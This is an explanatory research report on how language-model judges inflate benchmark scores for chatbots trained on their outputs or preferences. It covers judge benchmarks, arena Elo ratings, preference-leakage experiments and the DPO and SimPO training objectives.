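# Score inflation in language models trained on, or tuned toward, the model that judges them

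## How judge benchmarks and arena ratings work, and what counts as inflation

Score inflation is the part of a chatbot's gain on an automated benchmark that human votes do not match. Several popular benchmarks use one language model, the judge, to grade another's answers. Developers often train chatbots on answers written by that same judge, or on preferences that resemble its verdicts. This training can make a chatbot's answers suit the judge more than they suit people, so its benchmark score rises more than its rating from human votes.

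Developers use language models as judges because open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key for a program to check against. People can grade the answers, but slowly and at some expense. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. An evaluation that would have taken weeks of human labour now costs ten or twenty dollars, and developers can run one after every training experiment.

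### Three judge benchmarks

AlpacaEval, from a group at Stanford, compares a challenger model with a baseline model on a fixed list of 805 instructions. In its second version, the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads both models' answers to each instruction in random order and outputs a probability that the challenger's answer is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate as the average of these probabilities over all 805 instructions, so the baseline scores exactly 50% against itself. The leaderboard's headline figure is a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the length of the answers.

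Arena-Hard v0.1 has fewer and harder prompts. LMSYS, the research organisation that also ran the public voting site described below, built it from 200,000 queries typed by visitors to that site. LMSYS sorted the queries into about 4,000 topics, had language models score each query on criteria such as specificity and domain knowledge, and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The baseline is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the judge is GPT-4 Turbo. According to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the judge first writes its own answer and then picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" through a near-tie to "B is much better". It does this twice for each prompt, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model turns the judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

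MT-Bench grades each chatbot on its own rather than against an opponent. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and every question has a follow-up. GPT-4 grades the chatbot's answer in each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the mean of the 160 grades. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute grades like these would probably shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge changed. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a paper on a training method, reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 8.1 with GPT-4 as the judge and 6.9 with GPT-4 Turbo.

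| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | Nothing | GPT-4, later also GPT-4 Turbo | Mean grade, 1 to 10 |

All three judges come from one model family, so a chatbot that has picked up GPT-4's habits may do well on all three benchmarks for the same reason. A good result on one is therefore only weak confirmation of a good result on another. The benchmarks are also dated. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* notes that the official leaderboard has not been updated since 27 December 2024, and that scores from the GPT-4.1 judge added to the toolkit in 2025 are not comparable with the published ones.

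### Arena votes and the Elo formula

The human judgments in this comparison come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which opened in 2023 and had gathered over three million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, appeared in 2025. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking.

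The site converts votes into ratings on the scale that chess players know as Elo. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the expected share of A's wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

A model's expected win rate depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. At first the arena updated ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update describes the later move to the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the fixed ratings that make the whole history of votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The formula for the expected win rate stayed the same.

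A hundred points is a large gap at the top of today's table. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that in the ranking for the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 29th with 1482. By the formula, that 45-point gap means voters would choose the leader over Kimi K3.1 Pro only about 56% of the time.

### Turning a win rate into rating points

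The formula can also be inverted, so a win rate p against an opponent implies a rating lead of 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a benchmark's judge prefers a chatbot to the baseline 50% of the time, and 64% of the time after further training. The chatbot's implied lead rises from zero to 400 × log10(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points. If arena voters then raise its rating by only 30 points, equivalent to a win rate rising from 50% to about 54%, the other 70 points are inflation.

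In the rest of this report, score inflation means the gain on the judge benchmark minus the gain in human votes, with both gains measured from the same starting model. A high benchmark score or a low arena rating is not evidence of inflation by itself.

The conversion from win rates to rating points is rough, partly because it isn't linear. A gain of 10 percentage points is worth 70 rating points when going from 50% to 60%, but 141 when going from 80% to 90%.

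The prompts also differ. Arena-Hard leans towards technical problems, AlpacaEval towards simple instructions, and the arena uses whatever people type. A chatbot that had improved only at programming would therefore rise further on Arena-Hard than in the arena, even if the judge had no bias. Some scores are also adjusted. A length-controlled win rate estimates the result if both answers had been equally long, and the arena applies its own style control, so a careless comparison can set an adjusted number against a raw one. Arena-Hard uses five labels, and a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one, so its "win rate" is not a plain share of wins. MT-Bench grades cannot be converted at all, so one can compare only the models' ranks.

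Judge models are also more consistent than crowd workers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval* page, a single crowd worker disagreed with the majority of the other workers in about 34% of comparisons, while a single GPT-4 verdict differed from GPT-4's own most common verdict in about 15%. Noise pulls win rates towards 50%, so the same real improvement can produce a more lopsided win rate with the judge than with people, and this may explain some apparent inflation.

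Sampling error adds further uncertainty. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard scores extend about two percentage points either way, or about 14 rating points near the middle of the scale. These effects can hardly explain a gap of 70 points, but a gap of 15 is too small to draw conclusions from.

### What a judge's score contains

To reason about where inflation comes from, it helps to split the score into three parts:

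judge score = what arena voters would prefer + shared judge bias + judge-specific bias

This formula is a way of dividing up a score, and no benchmark publishes it. The first term is the score arena voters would have given the same answers to the same prompts. Shared judge bias is the effect of preferences that are common to language-model judges but weaker among voters. Judge-specific bias is the remainder, which is particular to one judge or its model family.

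An experiment by LMSYS on its own benchmark shows how the terms differ. The team told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to explain things in as much detail as possible, and changed nothing else. Its win rate rose from 23.2% to 29.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0% to 40.8% with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a gain nearly twice as large. Not all of the gain is bias, because detailed answers may be more useful and people also like length. In AlpacaEval's data, crowd workers chose the clearly longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the project's original GPT-4 judge. The bias terms should include only the part of a judge's preference that exceeds the human voters' own.

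The best-known candidate for judge-specific bias is a judge's favouritism towards models from its own family. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and they thought they had too little data to draw a conclusion.

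Kinship between judge and model cannot fully explain why a model scores higher under one judge than another. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8 to 63.6, but the score of Yi-34B, an unrelated Chinese model, also rose, from 23.1 to 46.6. Claude 3 Opus was a lenient judge that rarely rated any answer "significantly better" than another, and leniency helps weak models. Judge-specific bias therefore has to include how severely a judge scores as well as which answers it favors.

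In this decomposition, subtracting the score before training from the score after it cancels any bias that stayed constant, so inflation equals the change in shared bias plus the change in judge-specific bias. A judge that overrated a chatbot by the same amount before and after training would produce no inflation, because training has to move the answers towards what the judge overvalues. A second judge from another company can reveal bias peculiar to the first, but it will tend to repeat any bias they share, so detecting shared bias requires human raters.

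Human votes, though, are only a reference point. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard", because internet users may attend to surface features and miss factual errors. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, report good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This is fairly reassuring, since inflation depends on which answer people prefer, not on how satisfied they are. Voters can still be wrong, however, and when a judge spots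 a false claim that they miss, its score will differ from their vote and the calculation will count the difference as bias.

### How training brings the judge's taste in

Three training routes can move a chatbot towards answers that a judge scores highly. In distillation, developers fine-tune a student model on answers written by another model, the generator. In an early example, *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained a small LLaMA model on 52,000 demonstrations for under $600 and got behaviour similar to that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In preference tuning, developers show the student pairs of answers and train it to favour the one marked better. Meng and colleagues made such pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt, scoring them with a small ranking model and keeping the best and the worst. In reinforcement learning on a judge's score, the student writes fresh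 answers throughout training, and the algorithm adjusts it towards answers that score higher with the judge or with a reward model that imitates the judge.

AlpacaEval's maintainers warned about the first of these routes early on. The *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* page, from Stanford's Tatsu Lab, cautions that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models with longer outputs or models fine-tuned on GPT-4's or Claude's outputs. The caution is undated, but the page still describes the benchmark's first version, which used text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to May 2023. The project's documentation repeats the point and advises against relying on the benchmark for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model.

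The earlier statement about students, meaning models trained on a judge's outputs, was a caution, not a measurement. Dubois and colleagues later tested for self-bias by comparing five models under three judges. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself. Dubois and colleagues concluded that self-bias exists but is often smaller than the differences between models. However, the five models were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, so the comparison did not test the caution about students.

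In a test closer to the case in question, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on the full collection, with some 77 times as much text, brought it only to 6.00, but the model then scored 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 37.3 after training on the small set. They inferred that a small dataset can quickly teach a style preferred by GPT-4 "(or approximately human)". Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on whether people share GPT-4's preference. An MT-Bench score cannot show this, because a style that only GPT-4 likes would score as well as one that people like too.

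## Training on the judge's own answers

The simplest route to an inflated score is distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes one model (the student) on answers written by another (the generator), without ever looking at the judge's verdicts. Fine-tuning makes the student more likely to respond to each prompt with the generator's words. The student therefore learns the answers' length, use of bullet points, openings and endings, along with any knowledge they contain. If the benchmark's judge is the same model as the generator, or a close relative, the student will answer much as the judge would, and it may score higher for that resemblance as well as for being right.

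### What students copy

In an early study of this kind of training, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of text, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

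The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style closely. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time, nearly matching the 83% rate for a second answer sampled from ChatGPT. GPT-4 classed 98% of the student's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57% before training.

But the larger LLaMA's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15% after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions raised the score to 27%, so distillation can pass on content when the data covers it. Broad conversational data mostly passed on style, and Gudibande and colleagues suspected that crowd workers without expertise missed the errors.

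If human raters see the same gain as the judge, it is not score inflation, even if its cause is shallow. GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the crowd's, though it preferred ChatGPT to the student models slightly more than people did. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was unbiased, because the students were compared with ChatGPT, whose style they shared. A bias toward that style would have given the students little advantage. A better test would compare two students trained on answers from different generators.

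Students of different generators remain distinguishable, and in one study the generator affected the students' answers more than their base model did. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on answers from Llama and, separately, on answers from Gemma, Google's open-weight family. A classifier then told the two students' answers apart 98.9% of the time. Fine-tuning Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues reduced the classifier's accuracy at separating those two from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

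The traits that identify a model also go beyond formatting. After another model had paraphrased answers from five commercial chatbots, Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the right chatbot in 91.4% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. A student may also acquire its teacher's opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students took on a teacher's preferences about demographic groups from labelled task data that contained no opinion questions.

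### Preference leakage and its score

The first controlled test of whether judges reward this inheritance came from Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, a different team from the one that built Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues presented a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They define preference leakage as a higher expected score from a judge related to the generator than from an unrelated judge of comparable ability, for the same student's answers:

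E[score from J, related to G] > E[score from J′, unrelated to G]

G is the generator, J and J′ are judges, and the average is over prompts and the student's answers to them. Two models count as related if they are the same model, if one was derived from the other by fine-tuning or by training on its output, or if they belong to the same family, such as GPT.

The condition of comparable ability is there because judges also differ in severity, so Li and colleagues avoid raw grades. They take two students, A and B, trained on answers from two generators, and have both generators judge the same contest. Write W(A, a) for the share of comparisons that student A wins when its own generator, a, is the judge, and W(A, b) for its share when B's generator is the judge. The preference leakage score is

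score = ½ × [ (W(A, a) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, b) − M(B)) / M(B) ]

where M(A) is the average of A's two win rates and M(B) the average of B's. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%. Each student averages 50%, each judge exceeds the average by 10 points, and 10/50 is 20% for both students. The score is 20%.

A real case from AlpacaEval 2 is less symmetrical. GPT-4o's student had a 55.1% win rate against the student of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 36.8% when Gemini was. Its win rate under its own judge was therefore 19.9% above its average across the two judges. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% under Gemini and 44.9% under GPT-4o, so its excess under its own judge was 16.9%. The mean of the two excesses is 18.4%.

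When ties are impossible, the formula reduces to something simpler:

score = d / (4 × M(A) × (1 − M(A)))

where d is the difference between the two judges' win rates for A. In an even contest the denominator is 1, so the score is just the disagreement between the judges. The 18.4% above reflects a disagreement of 18.3 percentage points. On the arena's scale, one judge implies that GPT-4o's student leads by about 36 rating points, and the other that it trails by about 94. In lopsided contests the denominator shrinks, and the same disagreement produces a higher score.

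### The main experiment

Li and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained base versions of two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They avoided the publishers' chat versions because those might already have been trained on another chatbot's answers.

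The students in each contest share a base model and training prompts and differ only in which model wrote their training answers, so the design isolates the generator's influence well. The three generators then judged every pair of students on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompts. A later extension added Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives preference leakage scores averaged over the two benchmarks.

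| Generators, also the judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show leakage with both base models, and two show essentially none. Li and colleagues recomputed the Arena-Hard scores for the three original pairs on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts. The scores were clearly above zero for both pairs that include Gemini, but not for GPT-4o with Llama. The exact sizes are less certain, because rewording the judges' instructions moved the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. A difference of a few points between two rows therefore means little.

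The paper also reports that Arena-Hard generally produces more leakage than AlpacaEval, and suggests that its harder questions may be the reason. Much of the difference seems to come from ties. AlpacaEval's judge must pick a winner, but on Arena-Hard more than a third of the verdicts on the GPT-4o and Gemini students of Mistral were ties, which the score counts as a win for neither. This lowers both win rates, so the same disagreement is larger relative to them. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, as in the arena, the 28.7% for this pair falls to 17.7%, close to the 18.4% on AlpacaEval. For the Qwen students, 37.1% falls to 25.6%. About 18% is therefore probably a fairer summary of the Mistral result than the 23.6% that Li and colleagues use as their reference point.

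In the February 2025 version of their paper, Li and colleagues argued that the result for GPT-4o and Llama is near zero because GPT-4o also favours Llama's answers, and therefore models trained on them, which cancels its bias toward models trained on its own answers. They cited some MT-Bench comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2 79.5% of the time, against 73.6% for people. This is thin evidence, from an older judge and an older Llama, and the conference version drops the argument.

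The score against Llama shows only that the two judges agreed with each other. On AlpacaEval, they gave GPT-4o's Mistral student 61.6% and 60.3% against Llama's student. Llama may be a fairer judge. *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimates bias after controlling for answer quality, found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. But that alone would not explain the score, because GPT-4o's own bias should still have made it positive.

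### How relatedness and the amount of data matter

Li and colleagues ran their follow-up tests on only one pair of models, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. In one of these tests, preference tuning produced far less leakage than fine-tuning on answers. When the same model is both generator and judge, the average score is the 23.6% shown in the table.

Adding an intermediate model between the judge and the final model barely reduces the score inflation. In the inheritance test, the Mistral students wrote their own answers, the researchers trained new Mistral models on those answers, and the original GPT-4o and Gemini judged the new models. The score was 19.3% when the intermediate students answered the original prompts again and 22.3% when they answered new ones. A developer could therefore gain favour with a GPT-4o judge by training on text from an obscure open model, without knowing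 that this model had learned from GPT-4o.

The effect is weaker when the judge and the student's teacher are different models from the same family. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 8.9%. This setup is the closest match to the public benchmarks, since GPT-4 Turbo judges both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and it suggests that the effect there is smaller than the headline figure. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, from earlier series of the same families, the score was 2.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in architecture and training data. But those older judges are also weaker, and noisy verdicts pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the disagreement between judges regardless of model family.

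To test how much synthetic text is needed to inflate the score, the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share written by the generator, using 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The rest was written either by humans or by a mixture of other models. In both cases, the score rose with the generator's share, and no threshold separated safe mixtures from unsafe ones. Benchmark designers therefore could not solve the problem by allowing, say, 10% of the data to be judge-written.

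The findings on student size are less settled. Li and colleagues first concluded that larger students leak more, because Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher than Mistral-7B, but those models also differ in many other ways. The conference version tested 13 students from three families, with GPT-4o and Gemini as generators and judges, and reversed the claim. Scores fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion for Llama 3 students, and from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion for Qwen 3 students. Qwen 2.5 students peaked at 35.4% at three billion, a middle size. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may be able to learn only the features that recur constantly, such as format. The trend is small compared with the effect of rewording the judge's instructions, and no student scored below 23%.

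*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found no consistent evidence that training on Claude-written data raises the grades Claude gives. The study used Claude Sonnet 5 to write 4,000 coaching dialogues for trainee dental hygienists, then fine-tuned two small models, IBM's Granite and Alibaba's Qwen, on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 dialogues. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol graded both models. If Claude favours models trained on Claude-written data, its grades should rise relative to GPT's as the training set grows. None of the seven grading criteria showed this rise for both models. Of the nine statistically significant changes, three were in the predicted direction and six were in the opposite direction.

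This result is some evidence, but it does not contradict the mixing experiment. DeShong and colleagues trained every student on Claude's text alone, so the amount of that text varied while its share of the training data stayed at 100%. Students also pick up style quickly, as when LLaMA-7B got nearly all of its MT-Bench gain from about 3,000 conversations. After 1,000 dialogues in one narrow field, the students may have had little of Claude's style left to learn. The study had no students trained on another model's answers for comparison, and GPT-6.1 Sol was an outlier on several criteria, so it is a poor comparison for Claude.

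### What carries the bias

Judges did little or no better than guessing at recognising answers from their own students. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a single answer came from a model trained on its data, and which of two answers did. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either task. GPT-4o was right on 41% of single answers and 52% of pairs, Gemini on 53% and 44%, and Llama on 42% and 30%. Yet BERT, a small language model from 2018, could be trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The text therefore contains detectable traces of the student that wrote it, and the judges respond to these traces without being able to identify their source.

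To find out which traces matter, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn by then, so they used Gemini 2.0 as a judge instead.

| Answers judged | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
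| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cuts the score roughly in half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Li and colleagues conclude that style and format account for much of the bias and that wording matters little. The claim about wording fits only the Llama and Gemini pair, since changing the wording removed over a third of the leakage for GPT and Gemini.

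Any rewriting by Qwen is also a confound, because it gives both students' answers some of Qwen's habits and so makes them more alike. A control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing anything in particular would show how much of the fall comes from this effect alone. The remaining leakage is less surprising, since Sun and colleagues' classifier was almost as accurate after paraphrasing as before.

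A more general explanation is that judges favour text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) measured predictability by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. The study used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. Most of the open models tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether the judge had written that answer itself. A student's answers should be fairly predictable to its generator, so a judge that favours predictable text would favour them even without recognising them. Li and colleagues did not measure perplexity, however, so this connection is an inference.

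Predictability may also explain why judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from judges in four open-weight families, none of which judged its own answers. Candidates received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three. Adding a measure of predictability to the statistical model reduced this family effect by 61%, a figure the paper treats as a description, not as proof of cause.

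If style carries the bias, the bias should be largest on questions with no single right answer, and Li and colleagues report roughly that pattern. Leakage was 7.7% on mathematics, 21.0% on writing and 31.4% on programming, which they class as subjective because a task can have several good solutions. They also write in one sentence that leakage is more significant on objective questions, but this is presumably a slip, since it contradicts both these figures and the surrounding paragraph. When they sorted the judges' stated reasons instead, the scores ranged only from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness, which is too narrow a range to support much of a conclusion.

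### What the score leaves out

The one real strength of the preference leakage score is that it compares two judges on the same student, so the student's quality doesn't register as favouritism. Simple measures of favouritism compare how a judge treats models related to it with how it treats all others, so a good model looks like a favoured one. Awuni and colleagues found that one such measure correlated at 0.95 with the models' actual strength.

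But the formula doesn't include human opinion, so it cannot show which judge is right. In the 60–40 example, the score is 20% if people would split the two students evenly, in which case each judge overrates its own student by 10 points. The score is also 20% if people would give student A 60%, in which case A's judge is exactly right and B's judge overrates B by 20 points.

The measure also cannot detect a bias that both judges share. Suppose both add 10 points to student A for some quality that language models rate highly and people do not. A's win rates become 70% and 50%, and the score moves only from 20% to 20.8%. In terms of the three-part split of a judge's score, the measure picks up differences in judge-specific bias, but shared bias cancels, even though score inflation includes both.

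Li and colleagues separately had three human annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, with the majority deciding each comparison. The figures below, from the first version of their paper, are the percentages of questions won by the first-named student.

| Contest, by generator | People | GPT-4o judge | Llama 3.3 judge | Gemini 1.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
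| GPT-4o's student against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o's student against Llama's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama's student against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 17.1 |

Gemini overrated its own student by about 13 points in one contest and 19 in the other. GPT-4o overrated its own by 5 or 6. Llama overrated its student by 3 points against Gemini's and underrated it by 10 against GPT-4o's. With only 100 questions, each human percentage is uncertain by almost 10 points either way, so only Gemini's bias stands out clearly. The full set of 805 questions shows the same pattern. In the first contest, Llama, the unrelated judge, split its votes almost evenly, and Gemini's result was more than twice as far from Llama's as GPT-4o's was.

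A low leakage score does not guarantee that a benchmark agrees with people. The comparison between the students of GPT-4o and Llama has a leakage score close to zero, but all three judges favoured GPT-4o's student more than people did, by 6 to 14 points. On these figures, a developer who replaced a GPT-4o judge with a Llama judge to avoid favouritism would have moved slightly further from human opinion. The sample is too small to estimate the size of this shared bias precisely.

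Other measures do include an outside standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" judgment of that answer's quality. Wataoka and colleagues compare GPT-4's judgments with arena votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when people preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Both measures concern judges rating their own answers. Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to students when they tested ways of correcting the bias. They took human-labelled comparisons from existing datasets, which included answers from students related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, and compared the judge's errors in each direction. For the students in the main experiment, the only human judgments cover the 100 questions above.

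## Tuning on judge-style preferences

Preference tuning can teach a model to write answers that a judge prefers without training it on any text the judge wrote. A developer samples several answers to each prompt, usually from the model itself. A scorer, which may be GPT-4 or a reward model, then rates them. A reward model is a smaller model trained to predict which answer people or GPT-4 would prefer. The developer pairs the best and worst answers to each prompt and trains the model on thousands of these pairs.

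Meng and colleagues took all five answers to each prompt from the model they were about to tune, so the training text contained only what the model could already write. The scorer just chooses among these answers, but its repeated choices change how the model writes. If a model opens half of its answers with a short summary, and the scorer usually picks those, then after training on enough pairs the model will open nearly all of its answers that way.

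### The DPO and SimPO objectives

The best-known rule for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Earlier methods trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to maximise its score. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the model to minimise a single loss:

L(DPO) = −average of log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w the winning answer and y_l the losing one. π(y|x) is the probability the model being trained gives the whole answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before tuning began. The ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) measures how much more likely an answer has become since then. The answer's reward is the logarithm of this ratio multiplied by a constant β. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability that y_w beats y_l. This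 is the Bradley–Terry model again, so DPO fits rewards to labels much as the arena fits ratings to votes.

At the start, both ratios are 1, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. Pairs the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the original, because a smaller change in probabilities produces the same difference in reward.

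SimPO, the method Meng and colleagues proposed, changes the reward and adds a margin:

L(SimPO) = −average of log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so the reward is now β times the average log-probability per token. The frozen copy has gone. The margin γ means that the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by γ merely to bring the predicted probability up to 50%.

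Meng and colleagues dropped the frozen copy because a model generates text without one. In almost half of the pairs that a DPO-tuned model ranked correctly by DPO's reward, the losing answer still had the higher average log-probability. Dividing by length stops the model from drifting towards long answers. A long answer has a lower total log-probability than a short one, so without the division, training has to raise the probability of long winners far more than that of short ones. When Meng and colleagues removed the division for one Mistral model, answers grew by about a quarter and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

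Neither formula has a term for quality. The scorer's preferences affect training only through which answer is labeled y_w and which y_l, so what the model learns depends on who assigns those labels.

### Where the labels come from

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the common "binarized" version, in which the answer with the highest overall score is the preferred one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one. A developer who trains directly on these pairs is also partly distilling GPT-4, since many of the preferred answers presumably came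 from it.

GPT-4's labels carry information about human preferences. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer people had preferred in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human-labelled training data raised this to 71.0%, but the added data came from three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the added data raised the score only from 65.1% to 65.2%.

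PairRM, the small reward model that Meng and colleagues used first, was trained on a mix of human and GPT-4 preferences. LLM-Blender, the project that released it, lists six training datasets on the model card and describes them all as human preference data, but one is UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and another has "synthetic" in its name. The other four contain human choices, and one of them consists of votes from Chatbot Arena. The card doesn't give the proportions. UltraFeedback yields 340,025 pairs by Cui and colleagues' count, compared with 230,699 for three of the human-labelled datasets combined, so GPT-4's labels could easily outnumber the rest if LLM-Blender used the datasets whole. PairRM agreed with human judgments of MT-Bench answers 59% of the time and GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time, compared with 34% for random guessing among three outcomes.

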